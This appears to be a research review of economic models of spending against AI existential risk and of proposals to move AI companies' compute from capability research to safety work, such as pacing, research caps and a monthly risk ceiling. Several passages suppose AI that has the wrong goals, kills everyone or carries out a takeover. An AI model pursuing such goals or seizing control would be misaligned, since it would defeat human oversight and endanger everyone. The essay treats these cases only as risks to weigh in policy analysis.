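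Maxipok is also easier to agree on than a rule about making the future better. Governments that disagree about religion and democracy can still agree not to destroy the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values should shape the next million years. Each might try to make its own values permanent if asked to improve the future.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest replacing maxipok with a focus on "grand challenges", which are events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. This corrects the mistake in the world government example but is hard to use. Estimating the risk of a pandemic is already difficult, and nobody has a method for telling whether a treaty on space would make the future 0.1% better or 0.1% worse. Bostrom made a similar complaint in his email to Beckstead, warning that philosophers can keep weakening a principle until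 it means only "do what is best".

Maxipok leaves open how to reduce existential risk, though. Bostrom said in the same email that it does not favour direct methods, such as defending against asteroids, over indirect ones. Better schools or more honest governments might lower the risk more than any project aimed at a particular danger. People who accept the rule can also disagree about AI. One might think that slowing its development would lower the risk, while another thinks that careful developers should hurry to stay ahead of reckless ones.

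The defence also makes it harder to justify putting safety before everything else. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the argument it published, says that reducing existential risk is no less valuable in absolute terms than before. A donor may therefore still find that every dollar does the most good there, but has to check by comparing safety work with other ways of improving the future. Bostrom accepted in his email that the value of the future might vary continuously with people's values and their ability to cooperate, and that a more careful analysis would have to include such effects. Officials considering the world government could use maxipok as a reason to take the 1% risk of extinction seriously, but they would have to set the rule aside if they learned that the government would make everything afterwards 5% worse.

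## How much a society should spend on AI safety: economic models

Economists routinely weigh safety against other goods by asking how much consumption (the goods and services people use) someone would give up for a slightly lower chance of dying. Neither safety nor consumption has priority, so the answer is a share of income. For AI, the published answers range from none of income to nearly all of it, and a few assumptions account for most of the difference.

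### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 workers take jobs that carry an extra one in 10,000 chance of death each year, and each insists on an extra $1,000 a year in pay. On average, the added risk kills one of them a year, and together they receive an extra $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life for this group, the sum of what many people want in return for small risks. It isn't the price of any one person's life, since someone facing certain death might pay everything they own to escape it.

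In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk of death, or observe what people pay for smoke alarms and how much more employers pay for dangerous work. The US Department of Transportation used a value of $11.8 million in 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

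The amount people would willingly pay for safety differs from the number in Elvik's calculation for Norway, which was the loss of income that leads to one extra death. A safety programme can therefore cost more than people would willingly pay and still save lives on balance.

### A case that leaves out future generations

Shulman and Thornley apply the figure to a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They assume the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. The world has fewer than nine billion people, so each American's chance of dying would fall by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.

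At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7% a year, as if the whole benefit came at the end of the decade, which leaves $646 billion. The package passes the test on cautious assumptions, even if only Americans alive today count. With the department's main figure, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point fall in risk, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

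The least certain number is the fall in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a great many worlds like ours and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them (0.1 percentage points), but nobody has data on this. The estimate has some room for error, because the package would break even at a fall of about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious assumptions. AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion over the decade, out of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they itemise, and most of the rest goes on pandemics.

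Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one because the longtermist one has extreme implications. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should make extreme sacrifices for a tiny reduction in the risk. It might cut pensions, medical care and parks, or pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies. Shulman and Thornley think voters would soon remove such a government.

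They also think that stopping at the measures ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies would sacrifice little safety, because each measure leaves less risk for the next one to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered virus starts to spread and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point, and halving the other as well removes only a further quarter of a point. The cheap measures therefore achieve most of the reduction in risk, but this wouldn't satisfy a strict longtermist, who would pay almost any price for even a quarter of a point.

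For measures that mainly help later generations, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, Shulman and Thornley would rely on what citizens are willing to give. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

### Why richer societies pay more for survival

The value of a statistical life usually rises as people get richer, and the economist Charles Jones has studied what happens if it rises faster than income. An extra $1,000 matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, which economists call diminishing marginal utility. A rich person loses just as many years by dying, though, and enjoys more in each of them. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, writes the utility of a year of life as

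u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ, which economists also call risk aversion, measures how fast marginal utility falls. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. When γ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows.

The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is u(c) divided by the marginal utility of consumption and then by consumption itself. Jones later put this value at about 6 for the average American. If consumption doubles, it rises to 13 when γ is 2 but only to 6.7 when γ is 1.

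Jones uses this to analyse what he calls Russian roulette, in which each generation can do research that will probably raise consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone. If success raises consumption by 10% and γ is 2, people should accept a risk of up to about 1.6% today, but only about 0.8% once they are twice as rich. Eventually they should stop doing research.

In a second model, Jones adds research that saves lives. The result depends on β, the percentage by which mortality falls when spending on life-saving goods rises by 1%. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the shares of workers and scientists devoted to ordinary consumption shrink towards zero. Consumption still grows, because the few who remain become ever more productive, but it grows more slowly than it could.

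Estimates of β run from about 0.1 to 0.3, so a γ above roughly 1.3 is enough. Most estimates of γ are higher than that, though a few are below 1. As the model predicts, health's share of American research spending rose, from about 7% in 1960 to about 25% in 2007. Jones warns that health care isn't the same as saving lives, since it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, adds that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has risen sharply since 1970.

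Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a yearly risk of extinction. The society should stop when the value of a year of life reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. With a risk of 1% a year that ratio is 10:

- If γ is 1, the society should continue for 40 years. Consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three.
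- If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%.

With a risk of 2% a year, the ratio is 5. That is already below 6, so the society should stop at once in both cases.

Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens lives. Extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does, and an existential catastrophe also takes away years of life. Someone who expects to live 40 more years and cares only about life expectancy would accept any risk of catastrophe below 50% for a chance to live 80 more.

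### Jones's estimate for AI

In those models people can only use a risky technology or give it up. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. People should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in added safety as it would have been in consumption. Jones writes the condition as

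s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

- s is the share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, that goes to reducing the risk.
- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.
- δ is the risk that remains.
- V is the value of the rest of a person's life, in years of consumption.

With a life worth $10 million and consumption of $56,000 a year, V is about 180. If δ is 1% and η is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.018, which suggests spending about 1.8% of GDP.

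The full model lets η and δ change with spending. In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75%. The baseline gives no weight to future generations. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

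| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

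More effective spending can lower the best share, because people then need less of it to remove most of the removable risk.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations, with initial risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of values for the other inputs. The average share of GDP to spend on safety was 8.1%. The share was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

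The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's own figures. He says that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. But spending 15.8% of an average income of $85,000 for ten years comes to about $134,000 and removes only a third of the risk, which is worth about $33,000 on an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The formula expresses spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it overstates the value of life tenfold. With matching units, the baseline share is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Optimal spending would then also be zero in most of the simulations.

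The argument still holds for anyone who thinks the risk is higher. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. With matching units, a 5% risk justifies spending 8.3% of GDP and a 10% risk justifies 15.8%.

It does make the effectiveness of spending more important. Shulman and Thornley's package passes its test partly because they expect each dollar to reduce risk about 30 times as much as Jones does in his baseline. They had particular projects in mind, while he assumed a smooth curve on which the first dollar does only slightly more good than the next. If the first few billion dollars go to unusually good projects, a society could be right to fund those even if spending a tenth of its income would be a mistake.

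### The price of avoiding doom

Growiec and Prettner (2026) get much more extreme results in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner who decides for all of humanity whether to develop AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. In their model, this AI raises annual consumption growth from 1.75% to 30%, unless it turns out to have the wrong goals and everyone dies at once.

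If W₀ is total welfare without the AI and W₁ is total welfare with a safe one, the planner should go ahead only if the probability of extinction is below 1 − W₀/W₁. With a risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3% a year, that limit is 0.28%.

The limit is so low because the planner in this model has very little left to gain. When risk aversion is 1.5, utility is 2(1 − 1/√C), where C is consumption as a multiple of the level at which life has no value. Growiec and Prettner's results correspond to a C of about 47,000 today, as if people consumed $47,000 a year and life had no value at one dollar a year. Utility is then 1.99 out of a possible 2, and unlimited wealth would raise it by less than half a percent. A year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's work.

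Setting C so that a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, and leaving everything else in the formula unchanged, gives very different limits:

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk (Growiec and Prettner) | Highest acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
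| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

So the 0.28% limit depends as much on where the utility scale starts as on how averse people are to risk. Growiec and Prettner do stress that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, and they warn that nobody knows whether the way a person spreads consumption over time is a good guide to how humanity should treat extinction risk.

How much people gain from getting richer is also uncertain. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, infer from the rising value of a statistical life that Americans' lifetime utility may have grown more than fivefold since 1940. Standard utility functions like those in these models imply only about a doubling. If the larger estimate is right, growth may be worth more than the models imply. But with a different interest rate, the same method implies that lifetime utility fell by more than half.

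Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to remove the danger if nobody could stop the AI. They set risk aversion at 1 here, because at higher values the planner would give up almost all consumption. If there were a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction after 50 years, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, and about 25% with a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%. To avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would give up 87.5%.

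These results depend less on the starting point. For an immediate 1% risk alone, the planner would give up 19% of consumption with Growiec and Prettner's starting point and 15% if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption. The sacrifices are also smaller than they sound. Someone who gave up 87.5% of consumption would start with an eighth of what people have today, but at 30% growth would return to today's level in about seven years.

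The planner is paying for guaranteed safety, however, and no such guarantee is available. Growiec and Prettner conclude that humanity is investing far too little in safety research, but their model has no equation for how much risk a dollar of research removes. The amount the planner would pay for a guarantee therefore doesn't determine how much a society should spend on research.

### When other dangers remain

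The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the longtermist case for such spending by pointing out that high estimates of risk can weaken it. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. It can then expect to survive for about 1/r centuries, so removing one percentage point of this century's risk adds 0.01/r centuries. That is five years if r is 20%, and a century if r is 1%. Someone who thinks humanity is in great danger from many sources should therefore expect less benefit from reducing any one of them, because another is likely to cause extinction later.

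The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century gives an expected 1,000 more, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point adds ten expected centuries. But this argument depends on having a reason to expect the risk to fall.

In a growth model Aschenbrenner published in 2020, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. He suggested that people may now be living in a "time of perils", with technology that could destroy them but without enough wealth to want to spend much on safety. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, for the reason Jones gave, and they spend more on protection. The risk first rises and then falls. Faster growth could therefore make extinction less likely overall by shortening the dangerous period, even though it raises the risk at first.

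According to a summary of his paper *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers this the best argument for a time of perils but doubts that consumption creates the danger. The most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, in which case the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) focuses on technology itself, arguing that if some dangerous technology already exists, halting progress is not safe either, and further progress may bring both the solutions and the wealth to pay for them. That makes a fall in risk possible, but not certain enough to support the enormous values that longtermists attach to each percentage point of risk.

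A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* cites a different objection to Aschenbrenner's model, made by Shulman. The model treats policy as if humanity decided together how much risk to accept for more consumption, but real governments and companies compete, and each gains from its own progress while the risk falls on everyone. Jones made a similar point to Gilson about AI companies, each of which may reason that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. A society of such companies could get much richer without choosing to be safer. Jones suggests taxing the chips they use and spending the money on safety research.

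Thorstad's argument barely weakens cost-benefit cases based on people alive today. A background risk of 20% a century is about 0.2% a year, which shortens the expected life of someone with 40 years left by only about 4%, so saving that person from an AI disaster is worth nearly as much as it would be in a world without other dangers.

### Whether any model recommends spending everything

The optimal share of income to spend on safety is below 100% in all of these models. In Jones's model of AI, this is because marginal utility rises without limit as consumption approaches zero, as in the earlier square-root example. If extinction were certain without any spending, and spending could halve that risk, Jones's formula would give an optimal share of about 60% of GDP as he wrote it, or about 40% with matching units. If the initial risk were 1% but the lives at stake were worth a million times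 more, the share with matching units would be about 96%.

In some models, the share of resources spent on safety approaches 100% over time. In Jones's model with life-saving research, nearly all workers and scientists end up saving lives if marginal utility falls fast enough. Growiec and Prettner describe a similar result in Aschenbrenner and Trammell's work, where humanity avoids eventual extinction only if the share of output that people consume falls towards zero quickly enough. These are predictions about very rich societies. A society that spent 99% of its income on safety today would starve, but one 1,000 times as rich could do so and still consume ten times as much as people do now.

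In all these models, how much a society should spend on safety depends on factors such as the size of the risk. In Jones's baseline with matching units, a society that learned that the risk from AI was 2% rather than 10% should cut its safety spending from 15.8% of GDP to zero.

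## Proposals to move AI companies' computing power to safety research

The economic models treat safety spending as money that people could have spent on consumption. AI companies also have to divide their compute, the processing power of their chips, between training stronger models, making models safer and answering customers' requests. Since 2023, one large company and several groups of researchers have specified what share of compute or research budgets should go to safety work.

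### The shares people have asked for

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a team of its safety researchers 20% of the compute it had secured by then, as Gan recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The team was to use it over four years to find out how to make superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) pursue the aims its developers intend. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI had never supplied that much compute and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI had disbanded the team earlier that month, after its two leaders left.

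The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it didn't grow with the company. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20% of its 2023 compute would be 1.25% of its 2027 compute.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This funding would grow with a company's budget. But the budget also covers salaries, and ethical use includes work that has little to do with catastrophes, so the proposal doesn't determine how many chips safety research would get.

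More detailed proposals followed in 2026. In July over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible, which means deliberately delaying the date at which developers reach a given level of AI capability. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, responded in August with ideas for doing this inside the United States. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, gave the government four options:

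- Companies temporarily spend 100% of their compute on serving customers, which leaves none for improving models.
- Companies spend at least 70% on customers and at least 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research.
- Companies may use AI to automate AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
- Companies stay below a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% existential risk per month, which outside assessors estimate.

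Lifland and colleagues see the first option as a stopgap. They think the last option is best if the government has time to prepare for it and can run it competently.

In November two members of the group proposed a cap on capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with an example company, whose published percentages don't quite add up to 100:

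| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle chips | 7% | 7% |

About 70% of the compute taken from capability research goes to customers, and only about 15% to other research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself) by a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use it to set up something more lasting.

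A cap slows research by less than it cuts compute. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Cutting capability research from 64% of compute to 19% would then slow progress to about 58% of its former speed, if labour stayed the same. Tadepalli attributes less than half of the recent acceleration at the AI company Anthropic to AI itself, compared with an earlier estimate of 80%, because the company's research compute has also grown. This larger role for compute makes limits on research compute look more effective.

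Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives a reason to limit research as well as large training runs. If a government delayed only the large runs, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and capability could jump when training resumed.

Other proposals take effect only when AI reaches a certain level. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous ptd (2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of compute to safety by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, and more after that. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 169, and in one forecasting model, AI that outperforms top human experts would score 210. ptd bases the 25% on nuclear plants, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of capital costs. That is a weak basis, since nuclear engineers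 know which measures prevent accidents and AI researchers mostly don't. ptd admits that 25% isn't enough but thinks companies might accept it and so set a precedent.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes a similar if-then rule but does not say what share of their compute companies should move. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If companies crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move compute and talent away from that research. Companies could use these resources to spread existing AI more widely, or to make AI models safer and society more resilient.

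None of these proposals would give safety work all of a company's compute, and the only one with a figure of 100% gives it to customers. Lifland and colleagues' second option is close to a total commitment if the compute that serves customers is set aside. It gives customers 70% and safety 25%, which leaves at most 5% for everything else, so safety gets at least five sixths of the compute that doesn't serve customers. The proportion is far lower at present. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

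### The monthly risk ceiling

A limit of 1% existential risk a month would allow a company to run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4% over a year and 70% over ten years. It is also unclear whether the limit would apply to each company or to all of them together. If five companies were each at the limit and their risks were independent, the combined risk would be about 4.9% a month. Limits on single projects had the same problem.

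The ceiling is also high for an economist who counts only people alive today. In Jones's model of a risky AI, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a society should accept a yearly risk of 11.4% only if AI raises consumption by more than 68% a year.

Lifland and colleagues offer the 1% ceiling as an example, not a considered limit. They like a ceiling because it rewards whatever lowers risk. A company might choose algorithms that are safer but ten times less efficient, or go ahead with a stronger model once it has good evidence that the model is safe, and a fixed share of compute rewards neither. But the ceiling requires assessors to distinguish a monthly risk of 0.9% from 1.1% for an event that has never happened. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective, which makes the rule easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

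### Gan's model of three uses

Most of the proposals specify a share of computing power for safety research without calculating how much it would improve safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this for one company under assumed risks, and asks whether the computing power should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model covers the period from when AI can automate coding to when AI outperforms the best human experts. The company starts by using 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. If it keeps that split, which Gan calls full speed, it reaches the end of this period in 18 months.

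The company's total compute doubles every six months, and stronger models also make research faster. The speed of capability research rises with the square root of its compute. Halving its share of the total therefore slows it by about 30% at any given moment, and the company finishes after 22 months.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/0.05))

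where s is the share of compute that goes to safety. The first half in the brackets is knowledge that needs no dedicated compute, such as lessons from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Safety knowledge, S, multiplies all later risk by e^(−S). At the starting share of computing power for safety research, a given model becomes half as risky about every eight months. Some risk comes from each month that the company has a dangerous model, and some from each step to a stronger one. Slower progress means more months of exposure, but it also gives safety researchers more time before each step. If H is the total risk over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39, so the probability is 75%.

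A regulator then tries to minimise this probability under two limits. No stage of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival could overtake the company. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. That value rises with the square root of customers' compute, so reducing their share from 45% to 35.2% reaches the limit.

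These are the best results Gan found when customers give up all the extra compute:

| Division of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed: safety gets 5% throughout | 75% |
| Safety gets 14.8% throughout | 58% |
| Safety gets 25.8% at first and 5% later | 52% |
| Safety's share changes in up to twelve steps | 51% |

Customers lose the same amount under the last three, so most of the difference between 58% and 51% comes from timing. In the best of them, safety starts with more than a third of all compute and falls back to 5% by halfway to the final level of capability. Knowledge gained early reduces nearly all of the risk still to come. Customers also lose less by giving up compute early, when the company has few chips and its models are weak.

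If the risk at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%. These results are for an invented scenario and are not estimates of real risk. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that much more careful development would reduce the risk to 40%. He then set the assumed productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40% too. Someone who thinks the pause would achieve less should also expect less from the extra compute.

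The results also depend on the assumption that the danger ends after the 18 months, perhaps because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. When Gan let the danger continue in one test, a constant split with the same 11.5% loss to customers left the probability of catastrophe at 99.25%.

### Whether customers or capability research should pay

Taking compute from capability research adds as much to the safety budget as taking the same amount from customers, and it also slows progress, so researchers know more by the time each stronger model arrives. Starting from the constant split in which safety gets 14.8% of compute, Gan finds that a unit taken from capability research reduces risk by 25% more than a unit taken from customers.

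It also delays the finished AI. Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research postpones the end by 0.11 months, or about three days. The cost of this to customers depends on what happens to the research chips when capability research stops:

- If all those chips can serve customers at once, customers' share jumps to 95% at the end, so any delay costs them a lot. Each unit of lost services then reduces H by 0.084 if customers give up the compute, and by 0.062 if research does. Customers are the cheaper source.
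- If none of those chips can serve customers, their share stays at 45% and delay costs them little. Research then reduces H by 0.111 per unit of lost services, and is the cheaper source.

Taking chips from either source requires the same sacrifice when customers' share after the end is 63.5%. Other assumptions can change this threshold substantially. For example, if customers would hardly miss the last chips they lose but would badly miss the next ones, the regulator should start taking chips from capability research sooner. It should also do so if it accepts a larger loss of services. When that loss exceeds about 30% of what customers would have received, taking chips from research requires less sacrifice even if customers could use every chip it released.

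Safety research might also be much less productive than Gan assumes. If it were a tenth as productive, slowing down would add more exposure to dangerous models than the extra knowledge would remove, so taking the compute from customers would be better in both of the cases above.

The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how much compute capability research starts with, because a company that spends more on it loses less time for each percentage point it gives up. In Gan's scenario, if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, the extra safety compute should come from there, however much customers can use. According to its accounts, Anthropic spent at least 62% of its compute budget on things other than paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. Gan concludes from the second figure that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from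 capability research, but he acknowledges that both figures include free users and internal use, so the company's research share could still be below 64%.

This conclusion fits the AI Futures Project's proposals better than Gan's main scenario does. In that scenario, the compute for safety comes from serving customers, while Larsen and Dean would increase customers' share of compute from 19% to 51%. Both can be right about different companies, because a company that uses nearly two thirds of its compute for capability research can spare more from that research than one that uses half.

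### What would happen if safety took all the compute

Gan doesn't consider giving all of a company's compute to safety, and his limits rule it out because customers would get nothing and the company would never finish. But his formulas can be used to estimate the effect of doing so temporarily. Suppose the company stopped capability research for the first 12 months and then resumed it at full speed, and that its total compute didn't grow during those 12 months, as Gan assumes for his pause.

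| Use of compute during the 12 months | Safety's share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | 5% | 75% |
| Research stops, and safety keeps its usual share | 5% | 40% |
| Research stops, and safety gets its compute | 55% | 15% |
| Research stops, and safety gets everything | 100% | 9% |

Adding the compute from capability research lowers the risk by 25 percentage points, and adding the customers' compute lowers it by only six more. Customers would lose a year of services for that second reduction, which is more than twice the loss Gan's main budget allows, even before counting the delay to better models. Someone with an unconditional commitment to safety would still move the customers' compute, and would prefer to extend the stop for a second year, which would reduce the risk to about 1.5%. No stop of any length could reduce it below about 1%, because the company would still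 have a slightly dangerous model.

The weakest assumption behind these low numbers is that everything researchers learn from today's models will remain just as useful for much stronger ones. If some of it becomes less useful, devoting all the compute to safety research for the first year would achieve less than the table suggests, and some of that compute would be better used later.

### What counts as safety work

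A proposal to devote a share of computing power to safety research is unclear until someone decides which work counts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers like the ones people rate highly, is a well-known example of work that is hard to classify. Researchers developed it partly to make AI safer, but it also made chatbots far more useful and helped create a large market for them.

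Larsen and Dean would count such work as capability research, because their category covers anything that increases capability at all, even if it also makes models safer. They admit that the boundary is hard to define. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer a definition that is too broad to one that is too narrow, since they think classing harmless work as capability research does less damage than missing work that belongs in the category. They reject the simplest rule, which would class everything an AI company does as capability research, because companies could then not use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because letting outsiders use AI models spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

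A strict definition of safety research helps slow AI down but can hold back work that makes models safer. If a method makes models both more honest and more capable, a company that can use only 15% of its computing power for capability research has to test the method within that 15%, alongside its work on larger models. People who want to maximise safety therefore have to decide whether they mean doing the most safety research or the least capability research.

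In their second option, Lifland and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring companies to publish what they do with the safety compute, with limited exceptions. A company has little reason to use that compute for improvements its rivals can copy. But if safety research does improve capability, publishing it gives the improvement to every developer, including careless ones.

How compute is categorised also affects how much safety work a company appears to do. In Larsen and Dean's example, filters that check for misuse take 4% of compute and other research takes another 4%. Safety's share is then at most 4% if the filters are not counted and up to 8% if they are. The filters protect people from today's models, while research may protect them from later ones, so a combined percentage could rise while work on existential catastrophe shrank.

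Gan tested how much the classification matters by having a hypothetical regulator fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. When safety work had no effect on capability, the fixed shares were never more than 0.28 percentage points worse than the best constant split he compared, chosen with full knowledge. But when safety work also advanced capability, the regulator could do 5.9 points worse even with the small budget, if customers could use the chips released from research. The safety work then delayed the finished AI less than expected, so customers lost less and the regulator could have required more of it. This overlap helps Gan's regulator but defeats the purpose of the cap for someone trying to slow AI down.

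### Capable models and paying customers

Safety researchers increasingly use AI to do their work. IFP describes a project on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had about the same time. If such results are typical, the same chips will produce more safety knowledge with next year's models than with this year's, which is a reason to let capability research continue. Lifland and colleagues similarly argue for their risk ceiling on the grounds that companies that develop stronger models when it is safe to do so have longer to use them for safety research.

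AI may not help safety and capability research equally, though. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capability research will become ten times faster before safety research does, because their results are easier to check and they depend more on engineering than on new ideas. The forecast took about a week to make and relies on a very uncertain model. If it is right, a company that waits for AI to do its safety research may have dangerous models before it has useful automated researchers. The paper proposes giving safety researchers better access to AI tools, which requires capable models but not necessarily a race to build stronger ones.

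In Gan's model, spending early loses its advantage over waiting only if AI makes safety research more than about three times as productive over the period, and even that might not be enough. An increase of that size no longer seems far-fetched.

More chips also help only as long as researchers have ideas to test. If Tadepalli's equation also held for safety research, raising its share of compute from 4% to 11% would make the research about 58% faster with the same staff. A company that gave its few safety researchers every chip would soon run out of useful experiments, unless AI could also suggest some.

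Safety research depends on customers in at least two ways. Companies learn about their models by watching how people use them, and Gan's model includes this in the half of learning that needs no dedicated compute. Customers also help pay for the chips. According to Gan, Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as a year earlier. But he leaves revenue out of the model and assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does with it. His defence is that companies buy most of their compute years ahead, which makes the assumption reasonable for 18 months but not for much longer. A company that took all its compute away from customers would eventually have trouble paying for more. The AI Futures Project's plans avoid this problem because they give customers more compute.

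### Welfare, innovation and auditors

The proposals differ in what they expect people to give up and in what they require of the officials and auditors who enforce them.

| Proposal | Welfare | Innovation | Auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pledge | Customers keep most of the compute | Continues with at least 80% of the compute | None, so the public has to trust the company |
| A third of R&D budgets | Customers are unaffected | Can do with two thirds of the budget | Can tell safety and ethics from other spending |
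| All compute to customers for a time | Existing models are useful enough for now | Better models can wait, but applications continue | Can tell customers' use from internal use |
| 70% to customers, 25% to published safety work | Wider use makes up for slower improvement | Can survive on 5% and on published research | Can check the shares and the publications |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Benefits can justify some existential risk | May go as fast as safety allows | Can measure very small risks |
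| Cap on capability research | Wider use makes up for slower improvement | Can slow down for a year or more | Can classify every large use of compute |
| IFP's if-then rule | Cures and growth count against slowing down | Need not slow overall | Can set thresholds and notice when companies cross them |
| Gan's model | Is the value of services to customers | Brings large benefits when it is complete | Can observe and enforce all three shares |

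IFP argues that pacing need not slow innovation overall, because the chips and researchers it frees could develop applications such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This is plausible while people have barely begun to use existing models. But if a cure needs a model that nobody has built, pacing will make patients wait longer for it, and running more copies of existing models won't make up for the delay.

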